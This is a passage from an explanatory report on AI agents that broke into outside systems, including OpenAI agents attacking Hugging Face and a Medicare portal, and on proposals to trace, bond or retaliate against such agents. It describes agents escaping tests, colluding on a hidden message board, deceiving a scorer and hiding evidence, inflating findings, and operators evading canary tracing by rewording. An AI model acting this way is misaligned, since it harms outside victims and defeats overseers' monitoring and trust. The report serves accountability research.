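According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which seemed unrelated. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned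 up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

Attribution took nine days from the break-in, compared with the years that prosecutors needed to charge Navinder Sarao. It was quick because OpenAI, the culprit, contacted Hugging Face and compared findings. A criminal operator would have kept quiet. Without that contact, Hugging Face might still have traced the server name to OpenAI, but nobody can say how long that would have taken.

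OpenAI had chances to prevent the raid. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents misusing an internal service during the same kind of test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and added protections, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. Attribution was not an obstacle at that stage because OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

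### The Medicare portal and other delays

Because of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests, and in August it found another intrusion. On 18 June, one of its agents had accessed non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI said the agent had seen no personal health records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, citing government documents, that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, and someone there first saw the email the next day. OpenAI had sent it to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

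Other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Agents built on Google's models carried out intrusions in May, but confirmation came only in September.

| Operator and victim | Intrusion (2026) | Victim noticed | Operator knew | Victim learned who did it | Public learned who did it |
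|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | By 12 August | 10–11 September | Late September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google, victims unknown | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

The Australian government waited 84 days to be notified, and OpenAI had a record of the incident for the last 29 of them. Logs are typically kept for only 90 days, so a victim notified a week later might have had no logs left to check the account against.

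These cases are probably a small part of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. The incidents include agents breaking out of test environments, faking results or otherwise acting against their users' intentions, so not all of them were intrusions.

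### When people direct the agents

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign known as GTG-1002 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets and, according to Anthropic, broke into a small number of them. People chose the targets, but Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the campaign and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

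Some security researchers doubted these figures, partly because Anthropic published no technical traces that others could check. The percentage also depends on what one counts, because a program that runs thousands of scans performs most of the actions even if a person makes every important choice. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. These doubts concern how independently the agents worked, and matter less for whether the vendor could trace them.

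Anthropic could trace the attackers because every instruction they sent to Claude passed through accounts that Anthropic controlled. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days or so it banned the accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. No victim had to recognise the attack first. A vendor may therefore be far better placed than a victim to detect and attribute an attack, at least while the attackers use its service.

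Raiders can avoid this kind of tracing. Before Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, it considered that the agents might be running on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. If so, no vendor would have had an account to trace. A raider can also split the work between vendors, so that each vendor sees only part of it. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki page, describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit exposed that campaign after recovering the attacker's materials.

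Even perfect tracing would have done little to help punish the people behind GTG-1002. A banned account is easy to replace, and officials or contractors of the Chinese state are about as hard to arrest as the Russian officers indicted over the Olympics attack. Operators who intend harm are about as hard to deter as they were before AI agents, and may be harder, because agents let fewer people attack more targets and a limited penalty then amounts to less per theft.

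### Consequences for OpenAI

OpenAI is easy to punish by comparison, because it has a known address, large revenues and a reputation to protect, and it admitted what had happened. Yet its victim, Hugging Face, got little out of it. According to Help Net Security, the two companies settled the matter by letting Hugging Face join OpenAI's Trusted Access programme for vetted users. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but the FBI would not comment for *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

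Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control and led to a conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris meant to release his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. A prosecutor might show that OpenAI was reckless, but the law's central offence requires intentional access. Schneier's stronger point was that the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

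State authorities and private groups have mostly relied on civil law instead:

- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- In September members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, demanding answers (Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).
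- An AI safety group filed a lawsuit, as ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported on 30 September. It wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, on the ground that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", a line quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.
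- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the figure does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and that the allegations are unproven. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

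The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the most it could impose would be $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits METR used in its short investigation of the Hugging Face attack. A court might count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than the fine.

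The most serious consequences so far have probably come from OpenAI's own decisions. By 25 July it had stopped training and using the internal research model that was mainly responsible. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its other training. The Press Trust of India reported in September that, after a further escape on the 20th, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they can use tools. The pauses alone do not show whether OpenAI acted out of concern for safety, fear of regulators or both.

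OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He promised immediate notice of any future breach and a review of tests going back to November 2025. The government has since accepted recommendations to make AI companies report such incidents immediately and to create a regulator that can impose sanctions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It is also considering changes to criminal law and plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

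### Making a careless operator careful

OpenAI did not choose to raid anyone, so the deterrence condition from the first section does not describe its decision. It chose how much to spend on keeping its agents contained and on watching them. A penalty can still influence that choice, if

cost of a precaution < fall in the chance of an intrusion × chance of being held responsible × payment.

Attribution matters for operators who intend no harm, just as it does for thieves. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a harmful intrusion from 10 percent to 2 percent. If the operator would certainly have to pay $20 million for an intrusion, the precaution saves it an average of 0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million a year, so it is worthwhile. If victims identify the operator only half the time, the saving drops to $0.8 million, and a purely self-interested operator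 will not take the precaution.

But in both of OpenAI's cases, much of the evidence was in the operator's own records, so a penalty also gives the operator a reason not to look for intrusions or report them. Suppose an operator that reports an intrusion pays $20 million, while one that stays silent has a 30 percent chance of being discovered and paying the same amount. Silence then costs $6 million on average. Reporting would be cheaper only if discovered concealment carried an extra penalty of about $47 million or more. This incentive to stay silent is the best argument for rules like Australia's, provided that they penalize hiding an incident much more heavily than having one. Until such rules exist, companies decide whether to disclose. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support compulsory reporting.

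METR faced a milder form of this problem. It wrote that publishing harsh findings might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigations, and that this concern had influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

Publicity seems to have made OpenAI more careful. The company discovered the Medicare intrusion only because the Hugging Face affair led it to review old tests, and it still took a month to tell the victim.

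### What the agents expected

The best evidence on whether a penalty could deter the agents themselves is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report.

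OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts show agents joining even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one declined because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. Many also took some care to avoid damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever the intruders issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

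Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible exercises. Within hours they had worked out the answers by a forbidden route, but they expected the scoring program to check their method and disqualify them. This deterred them from simply handing in the answers, and they then looked for ways to deceive the scorer and hide the evidence. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face, which had seen only the agents' actions, thought they wanted the solutions. As far as METR could tell, the check the agents feared did not exist, and handing in the answers would have succeeded.

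So the agents responded to an expected penalty, but by doing something worse. The deterrence condition helps explain why. An agent with an impossible exercise fails if it behaves honestly and also fails if the scorer disqualifies it. Its chances of losing, q1 and q0, are both close to 1, so even a perfectly reliable scorer imposes almost no expected penalty for cheating, and any trick with a small chance of fooling the scorer is worth trying. Agents that already expected disqualification had nothing left to lose, like an expendable decoy in a group of raiders, and they volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own results in order to gain information for the others.

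Punishing these agents afterwards would have been almost impossible. Many of their runs ended on 12 July, before Hugging Face had cut off access and eight days before OpenAI knew what they had done. OpenAI later shut down the model that most of them ran on, but an agent whose run has already ended loses nothing from that. Whether the shutdown punishes the same agent depends on what counts as the same AI. OpenAI can also train future models differently, which may make them less inclined to raid. That is closer to correcting a fault than to deterrence, because it works even if the model never anticipates a penalty.

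There is little sign yet that the consequences for OpenAI have changed how its agents behave. On 20 September, after the company tightened its security, an agent running on another internal model left its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that account is right, detection had improved a great deal since July, but the agent still behaved much as its predecessors had.

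## Proposals to make AI agents traceable and to hold deposits from them

Hugging Face learned whose agents had broken in because their operator came forward, which a thief would not do. Some proposals would make agents traceable without the operator's help, while others would require the operator to put down a deposit. Both address the problem that an agent can misbehave under one name and then continue under another.

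### What it costs when names are free

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem in online communities as a game in which members of a large crowd meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. If names are permanent, the players can keep up almost full cooperation by cheating only those who cheated in the previous round. But if new names are free, a player can earn 2 by cheating, then change its name and pass for a newcomer.

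A large enough entry fee removes the advantage of cheating and then returning under a new name. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, so the average stay is ten rounds. Cheating brings in 1 more than cooperating, and the cheat has a 90 percent chance of still being around in the next round, when it must pay the fee again to get a new name. A fee F therefore deters cheating if 0.9F > 1, so F must exceed about 1.11. An honest player pays the fee once and earns about 10 during its stay.

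By the same calculation, an entry cost high enough to deter a large theft would also keep out honest players. If a single theft brought in 50, F would have to exceed 55, while honest players expect to earn only 10. No entry cost of this kind will deter a thief that never plans to return, because it won't pay for a second name.

Established players can also impose an entry loss by cheating newcomers some of the time, which the newcomers tolerate. With the numbers above, they have to cheat in 58 percent of their meetings with newcomers to impose the same loss of 1.11. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the other player gains only 1, so the practice wastes about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce. If players stay for only four rounds on average, the waste rises to 14 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large crowd whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium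 does much better. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would not reduce the waste much, because in a large crowd somebody always has.

A good reputation can give an AI agent a reason to steal. As Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent*, it brings the agent more business, and so more to take. Suppose an agent earns $100 a month and would need six months to rebuild its reputation under a new name. It would lose at most $600 by abandoning its old name, so if customers trust it with $5,000 at a time, it gains by stealing the money and starting again.

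Friedman and Resnick propose a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new name without seeing it, like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members can verify the signature, but nobody can connect the name to the person. A program that can copy itself is hard to limit to one name, so for AI agents the pseudonym would have to be issued to the operator.

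### Hiding a signal in what the agent reads

A thief with a throwaway name may still have an account with a vendor, because many capable agents run on models that a company hosts. The victim can see what the agent did and the vendor can see which accounts used its models, but neither can match the two. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to do so:

1. An authority acting for the victim, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive signal, or canary, in something the agent is going to read.
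2. The authority records when the agent reads it, and sends the canary and a narrow time window to each vendor.
3. Each vendor searches what its models received during that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them, then investigates the accounts itself or reports them to the authority.

If the operator isn't trying to hide, a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19 is enough to trace the agent. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model, but other software sometimes dropped the code when it summarised a web page before the model read it.

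An operator trying to hide can have a program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Each of these is common, so the authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent that tried to break into fifteen practice websites. The table gives results with five canaries, of which the vendor had to find three in conversations and four in the other two tests.

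| Setting | Traced, no evasion | Traced after general rewording | Traced after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Break-ins | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows every possible canary, though not which ones the authority picked, and rewrites any it finds. This defeats most tracing of conversations. But with nine canaries, the vendor still traced 84.7 percent of rewritten conversations, and the rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In separate break-in tests with six canaries, rewriting cut the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 percent.

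An operator that also knows how many matches the vendor requires can discard any material containing that many possible canaries. Ordinary material often contains that many too, so at the stricter settings used for this test, the operator would discard 84 percent of unmarked conversations, 46 percent of web pages and 43 percent of break-in sessions. Chocron and colleagues see this loss as a strong deterrent to evasion. It would ruin a customer-service business, but a thief with many targets can give up half of them and still rob the others.

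Even a low error rate produces many false matches when the vendor searches many conversations. If 10,000 conversations are under way during the time window, an error rate of 1.5 percent produces about 150 innocent matches alongside one culprit. Requiring six canaries out of nine cuts the error rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 innocent matches, but the vendor then finds the culprit only 79 percent of the time. The matches give investigators a shortlist, but they are far too weak as evidence to justify automatic punishment. In the model of retaliation discussed earlier, detecting more raids without identifying the raiders can even weaken deterrence. A second search with new canaries could narrow the list if the agent is still active.

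The test figures may also somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. The marked web pages and break-in sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material to examine, and the error rate for break-ins comes from only 150 sessions.

The protocol's largest gap, as with any tracing through a vendor, is that it can't trace operators who run a model on their own computers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that freely downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a thief loses little capability by using one. The protocol also relies on the vendor to search honestly and not to warn its customer. In the Hugging Face case, the vendor and the operator were the same company, so the request would have gone to the culprit.

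Tracing can succeed even when a theft lasts two seconds, because an owner can plant a canary beforehand in a decoy file that records when somebody opens it. This works only if the thief reads that file. A successful trace also ends at an account, which leads to a person only if the vendor checked who opened the account.

### Identifiers, and what counts as one agent

People can use an identifier to find out what they are dealing with before anything goes wrong, whereas a canary is useful only once there is an agent to trace. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier would lead to further information, which might include the company running the system, its safety certificates and past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history.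 If an instance started other instances, their identifiers could point back to it.

An attacker might alter an identifier in transit, forge one, or attach another agent's identifier to its own agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures help against alteration and forgery, but preventing the use of another agent's identifier requires a secure link between the identifier and what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with identifiers, especially where agents make payments or contact people. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, though a payment service might limit how often they do so. That limit would work like the bad treatment of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

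It may be unclear how many agents there are to identify. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems and use a group of small, cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the plan.

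Arbel and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an action to the person behind it, which a victim needs to know to punish an operator. Thick identity picks out a lasting AI actor with coherent goals. Without it, a court could not punish the AI itself in a way that affects its choices. They propose to provide both through a new legal entity, the A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property and be sued. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have reason to exclude any AI that might waste those resources or get the A-corp into trouble. Arbel and colleagues expect that each A-corp would in time behave like a single agent with something to lose.

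This is an untested prediction about how future AIs would organise themselves. It also applies better to trade than to theft. An A-corp must present a digital certificate to take legal actions such as signing a contract or disposing of its assets, but a program can break into someone else's computer without presenting one, so the victim still has to find out where the program came from.

### Splitting the owner's identity between two agencies

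Identifiers that reveal an agent's owner create a privacy problem. A person who uses an agent to book medical appointments may not want every website to know who they are, and a company may not want its competitors to see what its agents are buying.

China has built an identity system for AI agents that hides their owners from websites and other businesses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people from the institutions behind the system, describes how it works. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity, partly by a facial check, and gives the State Information Center only a reference number. The center links this number to the person's agents without learning the person's name. Each agent can then prove to a website that it belongs to a verified person. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to compel the center to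 hand over the number and then the ministry to match it to a name.

This largely meets the privacy objection to companies' involvement, because they never receive the name and so cannot sell or leak it. It also protects against a breach or a corrupt official at either agency alone. It does not protect against the state, since both agencies belong to the same government and no technical safeguard stops an improper request. The system does not notify the owner when a trace is made, and no outside body can currently check both halves of the trace. He and colleagues concede these limits, and also that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to combine their keys would resist abuse better. They consider the design defensible only where courts effectively restrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether that is true of China.

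The secrecy also disadvantages victims, who cannot find out for themselves who robbed them and so depend on an authority to pursue the case. Websites can block an agent but not its owner, who can register another without a new identity check. The authorities, however, can order all of an owner's agents cut off. By contrast, Friedman and Resnick's pseudonyms keep a bad reputation attached to a person but leave no way to find that person. A thief may also pay somebody else to register as the owner, and He and colleagues expect a black market in such registrations. Registration is voluntary, so its effect depends on how many services require it.

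### Deposits

A deposit makes it possible to punish an agent without finding its owner, as Ethereum does when it slashes validators' deposits. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a version for AI agents. The operator locks up money in a program on a blockchain and makes a promise about the agent, for example that an email assistant will write only to approved addresses. Software records what the agent does and regularly sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record, so that any later change to the record can be detected.

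A customer who suspects a broken promise files a claim and puts up a bond. An independent verifier checks the record. If it finds a violation, the customer receives a fixed payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the operator keeps the bond. An operator that does not produce a matching record within three days automatically loses, as if the verifier had found a violation.

The amount at stake has to outweigh the gain from a raid. Let p be the chance of forfeiture after a raid and w the chance of wrongful forfeiture after honest conduct. If the forfeited sum D is the raider's only loss, the deterrence condition becomes

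D > G / (p − w).

Hua and colleagues tested their checks on three collections of agent tasks. The checks caught a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent. After the researchers changed the agents to record permissions and other relevant details explicitly, those rates rose to 79.8 and 7.4 percent.

| Quality of the evidence | p | w | Forfeit needed per $100 of gain |
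|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | $100 |
| Hua and colleagues, explicit records | 79.8% | 7.4% | $138 |
| Hua and colleagues, ordinary records | 63.6% | 6.7% | $176 |
| Weak (hypothetical) | 20% | 0% | $500 |
| Weak, with wrongful forfeiture (hypothetical) | 20% | 10% | $1,000 |

If customers report only half of all violations, the amounts roughly double. The deposit must also cover every raid an operator's agents could carry out before anyone stops them. In one of the paper's examples, a reserve of 1 ether backs payouts of 0.1 ether each. After ten successful claims, the next customer has to wait for the operator to add more money, which an operator that has decided to disappear won't do.

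Deposits work well even when attacks are fast, because they stay locked while people respond. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that people can contest or undo a bad agreement between agents only at human speed. By the time they do, a thief may have moved what it stole.

However, the scheme protects only customers, because only a party to the session can claim. Most of the victims in earlier cases, including Hugging Face, were strangers and could not have claimed. Hua and colleagues also assume that the operator installs the recording software properly and that the agent cannot get around it. That assumption is reasonable for a company that wants to prove its agents are reliable, but not for one that uses them to steal.

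Somebody also has to decide whether the agent broke its promise. Friedman and Resnick preferred plain entry fees partly because fees need no judge. Hua and colleagues limit their scheme to rules that a program can check, such as a ban on paying a particular account. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) goes further and proposes automatically taking collateral from an agent's human owner once monitoring or a later investigation has found a breach. But a simple check of the record could not have settled whether the brothers who emptied Ethereum trading bots had committed fraud.

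Mistakes would be expensive for honest operators. With a forfeit of $176 and a 6.7 percent error rate, a groundless claim costs the operator $11.80 on average, before counting the bonds it collects from failed claims. Random claims are unprofitable only if the claimant has to post a bond above $12.60. Even a bond that large will not stop a customer who has learned which innocent actions the check misreads. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a paper on knowledge bases that agents maintain together, recommends isolating a malfunctioning agent instead of punishing it immediately.

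Customers may also trick an agent into breaking its promise and collect the payout. Hua and colleagues allow this because they think an agent should keep to its rules whatever a user tells it. But this makes the deposit a target, and a raiding agent could specialise in provoking violations. Destroying part of each forfeited deposit would make provoking them less profitable without reducing the penalty for breaking a promise.

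Entry fees and deposits may exclude operators with little money. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an entry fee that matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. In the earlier example, the fee would have to exceed 111 to deter the rich, but the poor would pay at most 10. A deposit burdens honest entrants less than a fee because they get it back. At an interest rate of 10 percent, tying up $176 for a year costs about $18, but the operator must have the $176 to begin with. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing time instead, but leaves the details to later work.

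The deposit could also depend on how much business an agent handles, so that newcomers can start with a small one. Gatta and colleagues include such a deposit in their model and warn that a larger one deters theft but also makes honest work more expensive. Like the validators' deposits on Ethereum, it would still be too small to deter an unusually large theft.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

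| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| x402, which lets agents pay for online services | Launched in May 2025 |
| ERC-8004, public registers of agents' identities and reputations on Ethereum | Standard proposed in August 2025 |
| ERC-8183, which holds a payment until an evaluator has judged the work | Standard proposed in February 2026 |
| Deposits backed by records of what an agent did | Working version, tested with 16 claims on a public blockchain |
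| Tracing by canary | Tested in the laboratory |
| China's identity system | Built, with a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 |
| Identifiers for every instance, and A-corps | Proposed |

Identification is further along inside companies than in open markets. Leading suppliers of identity software already register each agent and tie it to a verified person or organisation, according to He and colleagues. In open markets, agents could buy services from strangers three months before anyone proposed the Ethereum registers, and an operator whose agent has earned a bad reputation there can easily register another agent.

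## Proposals to strike back automatically

Tracing and deposits leave time for people to respond after a theft. A more aggressive idea is to let the victim's software strike back as soon as it detects an attack, without waiting for approval.

The case for automatic retaliation has some merit. A counterattack within seconds may stop a series of thefts after the first one, or reach the loot before the thief moves it. The thief who robbed Cetus, for example, moved $60 million away. Automation also makes the threat of retaliation more credible. Raiders know that a victim often has little to gain from retaliating after a loss, but a program set to retaliate will do so anyway.

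How much automatic retaliation adds to deterrence depends on why thieves were going unpunished. In the earlier illustration, victims detected 80 percent of raids, identified the culprit in one in five of those and then retaliated 90 percent of the time, for an expected penalty of 7.2. Certain retaliation would raise that only to 8. But suppose victims identify the culprit in half of the raids they detect and retaliate against only one in five of those culprits, because the thefts are too small to be worth the trouble. The expected penalty is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 50 = 4, and a program that always retaliates raises it to 20. So automation helps most against thieves who are easy to identify but not worth a person's time. It does not help identify culprits and may make identification less accurate, because a program that responds within seconds can use only the evidence it gathers in that time.

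### What American law allows

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into other people's computers, with no general exemption for victims. As IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026) notes, the Act still bars companies from indiscriminate "hacking back". Opponents of the ban argue that private companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and should have more ways to defend it, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026).

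Members of Congress from both parties tried to relax the ban with the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), after a 2017 version had failed. The 2019 bill would have let owners put a beacon in their files, which is code that reports the file's location if somebody steals it. Victims could also have entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, watch what it did or disrupt a continuing attack. They could not have destroyed other people's data or deliberately broken into an innocent party's computer that the attacker was using. The bill gave a defence only against criminal charges, so anyone harmed by mistake could still have sued.

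The bill would have done little about fast theft. It covered only victims of a "persistent" intrusion, which probably excludes a two-second raid. Victims also had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice, although the FBI didn't have to give approval and could have automated the acknowledgement. The bill died after going to a House subcommittee in June 2019, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

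Other bills would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. The United States last issued them in the War of 1812. The *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* would let the president license private parties to seize foreign cybercriminals and their property outside the United States. The president alone would decide who was responsible. Its sponsor argued that licensed operators could recover stolen assets and prevent further attacks (Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Schweikert Introduces Cybercrime Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act* (2025)). The tracking site wtfvote.us lists no action on the bill beyond its referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

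A newer bill from Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett would let these privateers keep a percentage of what they seize, according to KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats*. It went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Giving privateers a share encourages them to pursue thieves whom the victim would leave alone, but it also rewards seizing money from the wrong person. Suppose a privateer keeps 20 percent of a $1 million seizure and is 60 percent sure that the money belongs to the culprit. If every mistake is discovered, the privateer will hold back only if a mistake costs it more than $300,000. If half of the mistakes go unnoticed and it keeps its share of those, each discovered mistake has to cost it more than $800,000. The 2025 bill requires a security bond but lets the president set the amount.

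In July 2026 a Senate committee approved a pilot programme for private hacking (Waterman, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*, 2026). President Trump then went ahead without new legislation. His memorandum of 12 August, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), allows vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computers under contract to the government. WRVO's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not change the anti-hacking laws or create privateers.

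The programme is far from automatic, since a company needs written approval before each operation. Two officials oversee it, one from the Department of Justice and one from Homeland Security. They cannot approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to an armed attack. The departments may also require a company to deposit at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. As with other deposits, the damage could far exceed the amount held, for example if an operation disabled a foreign hospital.

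*Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. The presidential memorandum adds to both risks by requiring officials to assume that a foreign group does not belong to a government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. This lets officials act sooner, but an American contractor could end up attacking another state's hackers on behalf of the United States. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (CSIS, 2026) warned that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. The detailed procedures were due by 11 October and do not appear to have been published.

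### MonsterMind and the ways a counterattack can go wrong

The best-known account of automatic retaliation comes from Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency. In 2014 he told James Bamford of Wired that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which would search internet traffic for the start of a foreign attack, block it and strike back with no human involved. The agency did not confirm this, and there is no public evidence that the program was ever used.

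Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might retaliate against a Russian hospital. Officials investigating Solar Sunrise followed a similar trail to an internet provider in the Emirates, but they had three weeks to find the teenagers behind the attacks.

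Such relays also make retaliation ineffective. Suppose a raider loses 50 if a counterattack destroys its own machine but only 1 if it destroys a hijacked one. Once raiders know that victims automatically strike the last machine in the chain, they will all attack through hijacked machines. The expected penalty is then at most 1, no matter how fast and reliable the response is, and the hijacked machines' innocent owners bear most of the damage.

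Outsiders can also use an automatic counterattack to harm a competitor, by forging evidence that the competitor attacked the defender. Attackers who forge such evidence usually want to avoid blame, but when the defender strikes back automatically, provoking the counterattack may be their whole purpose. If the forgery costs $1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of triggering a counterattack that costs the competitor $50,000, it brings an average net gain of $4,000 to someone who gains whatever the competitor loses. A program that follows fixed rules is easier to provoke than a person, because an attacker can keep testing it with small intrusions to learn what triggers a counterattack.

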